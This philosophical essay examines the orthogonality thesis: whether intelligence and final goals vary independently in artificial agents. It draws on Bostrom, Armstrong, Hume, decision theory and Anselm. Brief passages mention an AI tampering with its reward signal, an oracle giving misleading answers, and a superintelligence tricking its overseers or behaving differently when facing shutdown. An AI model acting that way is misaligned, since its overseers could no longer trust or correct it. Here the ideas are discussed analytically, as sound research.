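# Whether intelligence and final goals vary independently in artificial agents

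## What the question asks and the terms it needs

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. One of his examples is an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Suppose this machine is better than any human at physics, engineering, persuasion and long-range planning, and uses all this ability to count the sand. It would survey the beaches, build finer sensors and protect its records from storms. It would consider people only when they helped or hindered the count.

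The sand counter might be impossible because so capable a mind would notice that the count is pointless and find something better to do. Thinkers in an older tradition, including Anselm of Canterbury in the eleventh century and Jonathan Edwards in the eighteenth, argued roughly that nothing acts without a standing inclination towards something. On their view the sand counter is possible, but an equally clever machine with no inclinations is not. Immanuel Kant also held that a human being's basic disposition must be either good or evil. If the same were true of machines, the sand counter could not be morally neutral, as it seems to be.

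These opinions are easy to confuse, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest.

### Intelligence and goals

Researchers do not agree on what intelligence is. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) reviews six candidate definitions, from IQ test scores to predictive ability, and proposes another that combines accurate prediction with the ability to benefit from those predictions. In the debate about orthogonality, the word has a narrower meaning. Bostrom uses it for skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whatever the ends are.

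An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how narrow this sense is. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures, except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on whether it is, because the man could still be excellent at planning, for example by booking every painful dental appointment for a Tuesday. John Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) compares the narrow sense with how economists talk about rationality. Philosophers sometimes call a person irrational for wanting above all to count blades of grass, while economists generally don't judge the wish and look only at how consistently the person acts on it.

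*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) formalizes a definition of this kind: intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In the paper's model, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent's score in one environment is V = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …), the total reward it can expect to collect, and the formula does not specify what earns that reward. An intelligent agent scores well across a very large class of environments.

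One illustration is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up, keeping the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best guess is one. If the player is instead paid for guessing wrong, the same knowledge of coins leads the player to guess zero or two, since either guess is wrong three times in four. The player has the same skill in both games but a different goal.

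The measure needs some goal, though any goal will do. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent with nothing to apply its intelligence to could still be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but nobody could observe such intelligence and it would make no practical difference.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means. The orthogonality thesis is about final goals only. The sand counter wants boats and electricity only for the sake of the count, and it would lose interest in boats if it learned that they didn't help. Because many different final goals call for the same means, an agent's instrumental goals are poor evidence of its final ones. Power is the best-known example of such a means, and Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that it is useful for a wide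 range of final goals. He adds that one often cannot rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing something about its final goals.

Some writers use "intelligence" to mean more than skill at reaching goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, distinguish instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a given goal, from general intelligence, which can also reflect on the goal and revise it. They point out that a person brought up to count sand could reconsider that goal and give it up. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses "intelligence" only for the narrower skill and calls the questioning of goals "wisdom". The choice of words matters less than whether an agent with great skill at reaching goals would also tend to question them.

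### Inclinations, agents and moral agents

An inclination, or motivational bias, is an agent's standing disposition to give some outcomes or actions more weight than others. Desires are the familiar kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory of desire treats desires as dispositions to act. An agent can have such a disposition without acting on it. For example, a woman may crave a mango but have none in the house and be unwilling to go shopping. An inclination also need not involve any feeling. The sand counter has one even while it sits idle, waiting for the tide to go out.

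An agent's moral tendency is the overall direction of its inclinations, judged as morally good or bad. Identifying an agent's inclinations is a matter of fact and prediction, but judging its moral tendency also requires a moral standard. The sand counter's inclination is clear, but whether its moral tendency is bad is open to argument as long as the beaches are empty. It is much less open to argument if the sand counter would flatten a village to reach the sand underneath.

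An agent is a being that can act, usually to achieve some end. On the standard conception, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, an agent is capable of intentional action, which is closely tied to acting for a reason. The usual theory adds that the agent's own desires, beliefs and intentions cause the act. A minority of philosophers hold that an agent can start an action spontaneously, without a reason or prior intention. Others find the standard account too demanding for simple organisms, which seem to act without representing anything. For artificial systems, Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an agent with a profile. A system can be more or less goal-directed and autonomous, and more or less able to affect its surroundings directly, plan far ahead and act for reasons.

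A moral agent can also be held responsible for its acts. Müller and Cannon give the two conditions that philosophers usually set for this. The knowledge condition concerns what the agent should have known when it acted. The control condition requires that the agent could respond to reasons for and against the act, including moral reasons. A guard dog trained to attack strangers is an agent with a dangerous inclination, but people don't hold it morally responsible. The sand counter might be in the same position, despite its intelligence, if it cannot respond to moral reasons. We can therefore call an agent's inclinations bad without blaming the agent.

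### Whether belief alone can move an agent

If the sand counter learned every fact, would any of those facts make it want something new? In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, part of his eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume gave the classic reason for thinking that facts alone never do this in human beings. He argued that reasoning traces causes and effects, which don't concern us unless we already care about one or the other. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts because he already wants to pay his debts and go to market. The arithmetic guides his actions but doesn't create that desire. Hume inferred that a desire can be unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief that something exists or that some means will work. He therefore wrote that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than suffer a scratched finger is not going against reason.

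The modern Humean theory of motivation keeps the core of this view. It holds that belief alone does not move anyone to act; a desire, or some state like a desire, is also needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) entry describes it as probably still the dominant view. One argument for it is that, among people who agree that giving to famine relief is a duty, some write a cheque and others feel no pull at all, which would be odd if the belief were enough to move them. A more sophisticated argument uses what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief is at fault when it fails to match the world, whereas a desire can persist through the mismatch because its role is to get the world changed. It is hard to see how a single mental state could do both.

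Thomas Nagel, John McDowell, T. M. Scanlon and several other prominent philosophers reject the Humean theory of motivation. Some critics think that believing it right to keep a promise motivates the believer directly. Others think that the belief produces a desire, which then helps to motivate the believer. They attribute the differences between donors and non-donors to other beliefs or to stronger competing motives. Against the argument from direction of fit, Margaret Little replied that one state can have both directions if they concern different propositions, since a virtuous person believes that something ought to come about and desires that it come about. Russ Shafer-Landau offers the case of a student who mistakenly believes that she wants to be a lawyer, enrols in law school, finds that the work doesn't interest her and drops out. Her belief seems to have led her to enrol without any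 desire to be a lawyer. Humeans answer that she enrolled because of some other desire, perhaps to please her parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not settle the dispute, and leaves open whether it is about concepts or about how people's minds work.

If Hume was right, no discovery about morality will by itself make the sand counter stop counting. If he was wrong, such a discovery might, provided the machine makes it and has no stronger desire to keep counting. Bostrom says that the orthogonality thesis can draw support from Hume's view but does not need it.

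### Four claims that often run together

With these terms in hand, the opinions about the sand counter come down to four claims:

- A: more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.
- B: an agent must have some inclination.
- C: that inclination must be morally good or bad.
- D: intelligence settles which of the two it is.

The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. Someone who argues that no mind can be neutral still needs a separate argument to conclude that a brilliant mind would be good. Defenders of the thesis, for their part, don't have to believe in minds with no leanings at all.

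| Pair | Can both be true? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | B removes only the case of no goal at all |
| A and C | Yes | Good and bad agents remain possible at every level of intelligence |
| A and D | No | D forbids good agents or bad agents at each level, and A allows both |
| B and C | Yes | C presupposes an inclination and adds a moral verdict |
| B and D | Yes | D concerns the direction of an inclination that B requires |
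| C and D | Yes | D picks between the two values that C leaves open |

A and D cannot both be true. If A is true, then at any level of intelligence an agent could have a final goal that gives it a good moral tendency or one that gives it a bad tendency. If D is true, all agents at that level have the same moral tendency, so one of these two kinds of agent is impossible. Bostrom's "more or less" does not remove the contradiction, because he means it to cover special cases, such as a very complex goal in a very simple mind, while D would exclude every goal that gives a good tendency or every goal that gives a bad one. A would be false if great intelligence always corrupted agents, just as it would be if great intelligence always improved them.

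The proof also works only if "intelligence" means the same thing in both claims. A person can consistently accept A for instrumental intelligence and D for general intelligence in Müller and Cannon's broader sense, which includes questioning one's goals, because an agent that questions its goals may end up with different ones.

How strong a claim B is depends on what counts as an agent. If acting always means acting for a reason, and a reason always involves a goal, B is almost true by definition. If an agent can start to act spontaneously, B is a substantial claim and may be false. Legg and Hutter use the word "agent" even more loosely, for anything that turns a history of inputs into a choice of action, including an algorithm that produces the digits of the square root of *e*. B is either false or empty for such an algorithm, depending on whether a fixed output counts as an inclination.

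C can be read in two ways. On the first reading, it classifies inclinations so that every possible final goal, even counting sand, is either good or bad. This does not restrict A. On the second, some goals are neutral, but no agent could have only neutral goals. This would exclude some goals from A's range, but it would exclude the same ones at every level of intelligence, and the remaining goals could still be good or bad at any level. Kant was also writing about human beings, who can be held responsible for what they do, so extending C to agents that cannot requires a further argument.

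D is easier to combine with A if D describes a tendency rather than a rule, because A is about what is possible, and a possible combination can still be very rare. Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* discusses a similar idea called "diagonality", that final goals tend to converge as intelligence increases. The goals they converge on need not be good, so diagonality is not quite the same as even the weakened D. Taylor also separates A from a stronger version due to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which says that making an intelligent agent pursue a given goal adds no difficulty beyond that of computing the goal itself. If intelligent agents with bad goals were possible but especially hard to build, A could still be true, but Yudkowsky's version would be false.

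Rejecting A also doesn't commit anyone to D. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against separating intelligence from values, on the ground that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That would tie intelligence to the organism's needs, but those needs can make the organism hostile to its neighbours as easily as kind to them.

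## The orthogonality thesis and the arguments for it

### Bostrom's claim and its exceptions

Bostrom calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where each point represents a logically possible agent. The graph doesn't show which agents people will build. In a footnote, Bostrom adds that giving a superintelligent machine a chosen goal might be hard in practice, even for engineers who knew how to produce the intelligence.

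The words "more or less" in the thesis allow for three exceptions. First, as already mentioned, a very simple mind may lack the memory for a complex goal. Second, an agent may not count as having a goal unless the goal plays a part in its decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. A list of aims in a file that the machine never opens would not count. Third, a machine that can modify itself might not stay intelligent for long if it had an urgent desire to be stupid. The first two exceptions mostly apply to unintelligent agents, so they don't affect the sand counter. The third does apply to highly intelligent agents, but it involves a peculiar goal, one about intelligence itself.

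Bostrom begins his positive case by arguing that human minds vary little compared with all the minds that could exist. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but by that standard their brains are nearly identical. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury or offspring, because evolution tends to produce such motives, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the range of possible minds with a number in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and the claim that some mind has a given property has that many chances to be true.

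This argument is a good reason not to assume that machines will want what humans want, but a weaker reason to think that a brilliant machine could have any goal. Yudkowsky grants that the argument would work equally well for any other property of a mind, and even a huge number of chances can't produce a mind with an impossible property.

### If beliefs can motivate

Bostrom describes three ways in which the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong and moral beliefs can motivate on their own.

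Bostrom first suggests that even if the sand counter's belief that flooding a village is wrong gives it some motivation to spare the village, its standing desire to count sand could be stronger. Intelligence also might not bring the relevant beliefs. The machine might predict the flood and the villagers' grief without ever judging that the flood would be wrong. Finally, Bostrom suggests that a system could steer the world towards a goal even if nothing in it works like a human belief or desire. A theory about what beliefs do to desires would not apply to such a system.

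To rule out the first two routes, a critic must establish two strong claims: that high intelligence always brings motivating moral beliefs, and that no other desire can outweigh them. The alien system is less persuasive because Bostrom says only that the thesis would hold if someone could construct such a system to pursue any given goal, and a critic of the thesis doubts that this is possible.

Bostrom makes a similar reply to moral realism. Even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty it takes to understand them.

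Parfit's example is a man who disregards pain on future Tuesdays, which Parfit called Future-Tuesday-Indifference. The man doesn't believe that pain hurts less on Tuesdays or that someone else will feel it. When Tuesday arrives, he cares about his pain in the normal way, and on Monday he can predict that he will. He simply has this preference, and it doesn't rest on a mistake that more information could correct.

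That is why Bostrom sees no necessary failure of intelligence here. A clever man would even plan around his own change of heart, perhaps by paying the dentist in advance and leaving his car keys with a friend. One could object that someone who will resist his own plans the next day is not a flawless planner, but Bostrom allows that an agent could be extremely intelligent without being fully rational about means in every domain. Still, the man is otherwise normal, so his case is better evidence that intelligence can coexist with one strange preference than with an entirely strange set of goals.

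### The same predictions with different goals

Simple decision theory shows how one planning skill can serve different goals. The planner estimates how probable each outcome is under each available action. It also has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much that outcome counts with the planner. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

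Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the planner takes action a, U(o) is the utility of that outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes.

Suppose a storm is heading for Boracay. The machine has time to move its sand records to high ground, evacuate a village, or build a sea wall that would protect both. It makes these predictions:

| Action | Only records survive | Only villagers survive | Both survive | Neither survives |
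|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the records | 0.85 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Evacuate the village | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Build the wall | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

We can give the machine four utility functions in turn, each assigning 1 to outcomes that meet its goal and 0 to the rest. For the sand counter, moving the records has an expected utility of 0.85 + 0.10 = 0.95, because the records survive in the two outcomes with those probabilities.

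| What the machine wants | Move the records | Evacuate the village | Build the wall | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The records survive | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Move the records |
| The villagers survive | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Evacuate the village |
| Both survive | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 | Build the wall |
| The villagers die | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Move the records |

The four machines make the same predictions with the same accuracy, but their choices depend on their goals. If such walls hold in 60% of storms, the average squared error of the forecast about the wall is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 for all four. The sand counter and the machine whose goal is the villagers' deaths make the same choice, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them in this storm.

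Now suppose the machine becomes a better engineer and can build a wall that holds with probability 0.97. The sand counter will build the wall, since 0.97 is more than 0.95, and so will the machine that wants to save the villagers. The sand counter has become much better for the village without caring about it any more. The hostile machine still moves the records. Better behaviour from a more capable machine therefore does not prove that its goals have improved.

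Tarsney points out that maximizing expected utility is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. In the special case where a utility function gives every outcome the same number, all actions tie. Tarsney also calls it a substantive assumption that an agent maximizes expected utility at all, and he is sceptical of the argument that any sufficiently optimized agent can be treated as if it did. The example shows that a planner of this design can have very different goals, but not that every intelligent system keeps its predictions and goals in separate tables.

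### Armstrong's argument for a narrower thesis

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a longer defence of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He begins by conceding that the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as becoming much less efficient, or proving a mathematical statement constructed so that a more intelligent version of the agent could not prove it. Other goals are too unwieldy. An agent could not function if writing down its goal took five planets' worth of material or checking what the goal was took twenty years.

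Armstrong sets these goals aside. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's intelligence. He concentrates on high intelligence because one can always make an agent less capable. His thesis is about which agents can exist, not how an agent's goals change as it grows more intelligent. For agents that people could build, he defends an even weaker claim, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals.

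A commenter on an earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence* thought that even "more or less any" was too broad. If a goal is a ranking of possible states of the world, and there are infinitely many of these, then there are more goals than any language could express. The commenter proposed the more modest claim that if an agent with a certain goal is possible, a significantly more intelligent agent with the same goal is possible too. This claim still supports the possibility of an intelligent sand counter, since a crude machine for counting grains is easy to imagine.

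#### Agents in theory

Armstrong's first examples of highly intelligent agents are purely mathematical. The best known is AIXI, from Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, and even computable versions need enormous resources. Armstrong argues that one can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, and that AIXI will pursue whatever signal it receives.

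However, an agent that maximizes a reward signal doesn't quite have the goal that the signal is meant to represent. An agent rewarded for counting sand might find it easier to tamper with the signal than to count the sand. Arbital acknowledges a related limit for AIXI-tl, a computable variant of AIXI. AIXI-tl can have goals only about its sensory data, and it would be hard to give it a goal about the world, such as creating massive diamonds. Yudkowsky doesn't count this against the thesis, which requires only that, for each goal, at least one possible design can have it.

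In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replaced AIXI's reward with a utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and perceptions. They proved that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility as precisely as one likes. This greatly widens the range of goals the agent can have, though utility still depends on what the agent does and perceives, not directly on the outside world.

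For some goals, an agent still cannot maximise expected utility. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent is rewarded only the first time it takes a certain action, and the reward at step t is 1 − 1/t. Acting at step 10 earns 0.9, and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever earns nothing, so there is no best policy. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, Peter de Blanc (2009) showed that if a utility function has no upper limit and the agent considers all computable hypotheses, the expected utility of every policy is undefined under some further assumptions. He admits that one of these assumptions may be implausible. A machine that valued every additional paperclip equally, without limit, could run into this problem. The sand counter would not, since the sand on Boracay is finite. These cases add to Armstrong's list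 of exceptions, but they don't favour good goals over bad ones.

#### From theory to the real world

To get from AIXI to agents that could physically exist, Armstrong imagines an AIXI-like being with some goal G. It designs the best agent for pursuing G that our universe allows. If the design succeeds, a highly capable agent with goal G can exist, even though its designer cannot. Armstrong then lists what someone who denies this must accept about at least one goal G:

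- No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
- A designer with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to create one.
- A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years and huge resources.
- A well-resourced human society that badly wanted to achieve G could not do so.
- The same would be true of any alien society.
- No pattern of rewards could train a capable agent to pursue G.
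- No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one.

Armstrong says the later claims all follow from the first, so the list adds no independent evidence. It does show how much a critic has to rule out. The list is most convincing for goals people can understand. A rich society that badly wanted to count Boracay's sand could surely organize the work. But if its citizens counted the sand for pay or out of fear, counting it would not be their final goal. The example would then show only that the goal is achievable, which is less than Armstrong needs.

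#### Human-level machines

Armstrong next asks which goals people could give a machine about as capable as an average human. If the machine had an explicit utility function, its designers could simply replace it with another. Many possible designs have no such function, so he offers other arguments.

The strongest argument for the orthogonality thesis appeals to the variety of human goals. Humanity includes saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists. If engineers could make a digital copy of a person's mind, the copy would have that person's goals. The engineers wouldn't need to separate the goals from the intelligence, because they would copy both together. But the argument covers only goals that some human has had. Armstrong also considers replacing "saving lives" with "making paperclips" in the mind of a devoted charity worker. This would require separating the goals from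 the intelligence, and he calls it more speculative.

Armstrong also imagines building a threat into the machine. One part would be intelligent and care above all about its own survival. The other would measure progress towards G and punish or erase the intelligent part if progress was too slow. The intelligent part would then work hard for G, as people sometimes do at gunpoint. This design needs a reliable measure of G that the intelligent part can't fool. Armstrong thinks a human-like mind would quickly adopt G as its own goal. If the intelligent part doesn't, the machine as a whole pursues G while its most intelligent part still cares above all about surviving.

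#### Superhuman machines and the oracle

Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable for machines more capable than any human. He distinguishes two ways it could fail. Under "incompleteness", large categories of goals would be impossible for any superintelligence designed by humans. Under "convergence", all such machines would end up with one of a small set of goals.

Against convergence, he points out that designers usually want their machine to keep the goal they chose, and would try to prevent any drift they suspected. For convergence to hold, they would have to fail every time, even if they knew about the drift in advance. He also asks why failed attempts should all end in the same few goals, when accidents and bugs seem more likely to produce varied ones. He admits that his arguments are weaker against incompleteness, because some kinds of goal might be impossible for such a machine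 to have.

His best-known argument at this stage concerns an oracle, a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the world. If someone connects an oracle to a human-level machine with goal G, the two together form a superintelligent agent with goal G. The human-level machine queries the oracle about what would happen if it took various actions, then chooses the action that best serves G. In the storm example, the oracle would supply the table of probabilities and the other machine the utilities.

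The argument works well if an honest oracle can exist. But the human-level machine might never think of the best plans and would then have to ask the oracle to search for them. A superintelligence with goals of its own might also give misleading answers. A critic could therefore accept that superintelligence is possible and still deny that anyone could build an oracle.

A recent theorem makes this denial harder. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to pursue many multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can extract the model from the agent's policy. Their method asks the agent to pursue either of two incompatible goals and observes which one it goes for. Its choice carries information about which is more likely to succeed, and enough such choices reveal the probabilities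 in the environment. If the agent can handle goals of up to n steps, with a success rate at most a fraction δ below the best possible, the error in estimating a probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 when n = 11 and about 0.07 when n = 101. Better long-range planners therefore yield more accurate models. An extracted model could serve as something like an oracle, whatever the agent's goals.

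The theorem covers environments that are finite, unchanging and fully visible to the agent, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond full visibility. Richens and colleagues also assume an agent that already accepts many different goals as instructions. This is a more important limit, because an agent with one fixed goal might refuse such instructions. They also proved that it may be impossible to recover a useful model from agents that pursue only immediate results.

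Armstrong adds several other tricks for getting a superintelligence to serve a chosen goal, and ends with a second list of what a critic must accept. For some goal G:

- A being with goal G could build a superintelligence, but never one that shares its goal, even though such a superintelligence could exist.
- Goal G could not arise by accident, and errors would not significantly widen the range of goals.
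- Nobody could build an oracle or general-purpose planner, or put a superintelligence's planning skill to another use.
- A superintelligence could always trick its overseers, however careful they were.
- People could make an algorithm take certain actions for a day if it were to keep running afterwards, but not if they were going to switch it off.
- An AI would always come to care about things in the real world for their own sake, so nobody could bargain with it by controlling a fictional world it cared about.
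- No other trick could constrain its goals.

A critic doesn't have to accept all of these. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that people might trick or blackmail a superintelligence into giving advice for malicious ends even if its own motives were always kind. Controlling a machine's behaviour is different from choosing its final goal, so the items about overseers and switching off are weaker evidence for the thesis than the one about a designer who tries to pass on its own goal and always fails.

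### Whether engineers can swap goals

Several of these arguments assume that someone can change a system's goal without changing its intelligence. The storm example and Armstrong's case of an explicit utility function make this assumption openly. The oracle argument requires at least that a system's predictions can be used for another goal. The argument from digital copies of people requires no such assumption.

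*Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) describes the kind of system in which the assumption holds. A world model predicts the consequences of actions, a reward function ranks them, and a planner finds the best plan. Engineers can replace any one of these parts without changing the others. But working out every plan from scratch takes a lot of computation, so engineers often train a system to respond well directly. The paper explains that this is far more efficient, but that what the system learns for one reward may be very bad for another. A sand counter with years of practice at protecting records might know a lot about waterproof boxes and almost nothing about evacuating a village, so it would need to learn new skills if someone replaced its goal.

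This is a problem for switching the goal of a finished system, but engineers could still train a different system for each goal from the start. *Orthogonality is expensive* calls the first possibility orthogonality "at runtime" and the second orthogonality "in design". Bostrom's thesis requires only that each system could exist.

Recent robotics research offers a partial test of goal switching. Behavioural foundation models learn a range of behaviours in a simulated environment before anyone specifies which results are good. A user then supplies a reward function, and the model retrieves a suitable behaviour without further training by approximating the reward as a weighted sum of features it has already learned. In theory, the model retrieves the best behaviour if some weighted sum matches the reward exactly, but performance can suffer if none does.

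Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) studied these failures in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*. The usual method minimizes the average error in the approximated rewards. When the best states are rare, it can fit the many mediocre states well and misjudge the few that matter most. Tu and colleagues proved that the loss from using approximate rewards is at most the largest reward error multiplied by a measure of how much the model's path through the environment differs from the best one. They then developed a way of choosing the weights that also tries to keep high-reward states ranked above low-reward ones. With one type of model, it raised the success rate on a maze task from 77.5% to 88.8%. It also improved performance on 42 of 45 tasks for a simulated humanoid. They changed only how the trained model interpreted the reward, so some of its apparent lack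 of skill came from a poor translation of the goal.

These models show that real systems can take on new goals after training, and that some goals fit much better than others. The goals are simulated tasks such as walking and reaching a location, so the results don't show how easily a system with broad knowledge of the world could swap one final goal for another.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* raises a deeper objection. It argues that an agent that judged everything by a single separate goal would face the "frame problem", the difficulty of working out what is relevant without considering everything. An agent in the real world faces far too many possible sequences of events to examine them all. Even a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms. Living things cope because many specific values, such as a dislike of bitter tastes, direct their attention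 to what is likely to matter.

This is a strong objection to a machine that tries to calculate how every possible action would affect the sand count, but a weaker one to a machine that learns shortcuts. The second machine could learn to avoid storms and broken sensors because they have spoiled its counts before, much as an animal avoids bitter food. Its goal and its knowledge would then be so entangled that swapping in another goal would be hard, but it would still be an intelligent machine whose goal was to count sand. *The Obliqueness Thesis* holds that agents tend not to divide neatly into separate parts for values and beliefs. If so, goals and intelligence may influence each other in many ways, even if a wide range of combinations remains possible.

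### Four readings of the thesis

People use the orthogonality thesis to support claims of very different strength:

- Possible: highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal could exist.
- Buildable: people could make them.
- No harder: an unusual goal adds no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve it.
- Uncorrelated: among the systems people actually make, intelligence tells us nothing about goals.

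The case that such agents are possible is strong, at least for intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense and with the exceptions already described. Expected-utility planners are a simple model of them, and Armstrong's critics would have to explain why no process could produce a capable agent with some particular goal.

The case that people could build intelligent agents with a given final goal is good for goals close to human ones and less certain for others. Armstrong says his results do not prove the thesis for agents that people could build, though he thinks they make it more likely.

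Arbital gives a weak and a strong form of the thesis, which correspond roughly to "possible" and "no harder". The weak form says that some possible agent pursues the goal of making paperclips, because that goal is tractable. The strong form says that this agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and is "as tractable as the goal". Yudkowsky supports this with a thought experiment in which aliens offer humanity a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many paperclips, and they would still remember to eat. Yudkowsky argues that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason at least as well about how to make them. The test excludes goals that no one could achieve for any payment, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

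The thought experiment shows that planning for paperclips is no harder than planning for many other things. But the people in it want the money, so it doesn't settle whether an agent could want paperclips for their own sake and remain just as capable. Yudkowsky accepts that the strong form could be false. Evidence that an agent had special difficulty keeping any goal other than kindness to all sentient life would count against the strong form.

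Even if the strong form is true, it might be hard to give a machine the right goal. The strong form concerns how complicated the finished agent must be, but engineers also have to find that agent among all the others they might produce. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build a machine that counts sand than one with human-like values. If he is right, the difference may come from the complexity of human values rather than from any conflict between those values and intelligence.

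The word "orthogonal" can suggest a statistical claim, that intelligence and final goals are uncorrelated. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* reports an informal poll in which 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between the two. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. These samples are tiny, and the author notes that some respondents may have read "no relationship" as "no strict logical implication", but the results suggest that the word "orthogonal" can mislead.

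Arguments about what is possible have very little bearing on this claim. If a hundred companies each built a highly capable machine and ninety-five of the machines were kind, the other five would show that intelligence does not guarantee kindness, but knowing that a machine was one of the hundred would still be a good reason to expect it to be kind. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* lists several ways such a pattern could arise. Copying evolved minds might be the most practical route to intelligence, or an agent might need some real sense of social responsibility to understand social behaviour. Most developers also want machines whose goals are compatible with human life. Their choices could produce a correlation even if every goal were equally easy to build, provided they could recognize a bad goal before releasing the machine.

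## Whether an agent with no inclination could begin to act

The arguments for the orthogonality thesis all concern agents that already want something. Claim B, that an agent must have some inclination, concerns the case of an agent that wants nothing. Suppose engineers build the sand counter with all its sensors, knowledge and planning skill but don't make it care about anything, even sand. Could the machine then give itself a goal? Anselm of Canterbury asked almost the same question about an angel.

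### Anselm's unfinished angel

In Anselm's late eleventh-century dialogue *On the Fall of the Devil*, a teacher and a student discuss how the devil can be to blame for falling if creatures have only what God gives them. The student infers that the devil failed to persevere in goodness because God never gave him perseverance, so the fault seems to be God's. The teacher answers that a person can also lack a gift because he refused it. This raises the question of what in an angel could accept or refuse such a gift. Barnwell, in *Why Can't the Devil Get a Second Chance?*, describes the related puzzle of how the devil could have sinned in the first place if God gave him a good will and good desires.

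Gibson explains in *Anselm on Freedom and Grace* that Anselm uses the word "will" for the faculty of willing, for the inclinations that dispose this faculty towards some things, and for a particular act of choice. Anselm compares the faculty to eyesight, since a person can have the power to see a mountain when none is in view. According to Gibson, Anselm argues in chapter 12 of the dialogue that the faculty can't produce choices without inclinations.

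In that chapter, the teacher imagines God making an angel bit by bit and pausing when it is able to will but does not yet will anything. The teacher argues that whatever moves itself to will must first will to do so. Since this angel wills nothing, it "cannot have its first willing of itself," in the translation quoted in *St. Anselm on Sin and Free Will* (2013). The student thinks that if the angel moved without willing, something else would be moving it, except perhaps in cases like blinking at a blow.

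In chapter 13, God gives the angel one inclination, towards happiness. Anselm means happiness in the sense of advantage, which animals also seek. The student asks how an angel that can will only happiness could will the things that lead to it. The teacher replies that someone who wills one thing for the sake of another wills only the second. *Anselm's 'On the Fall of the Devil' and the Will for Happiness* (2013) objects that such a person wills both. That seems right, since someone who takes medicine to get well also wills to take the medicine. But Anselm needs only the weaker point that happiness is the angel's one final goal, just as the count is the sand counter's one final goal.

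This angel wants as much happiness as it can conceive of. It knows that nothing is higher than God, so it wants to be like God. Christians traditionally regard that wish as the devil's sin, but Anselm says this angel is neither just nor unjust, because it has only the inclination God gave it and wills as it does from necessity.

In chapter 14, God instead gives the angel only an inclination to will what is right. It always wills as it should, but Anselm reaches the same verdict, because the angel could not will otherwise.

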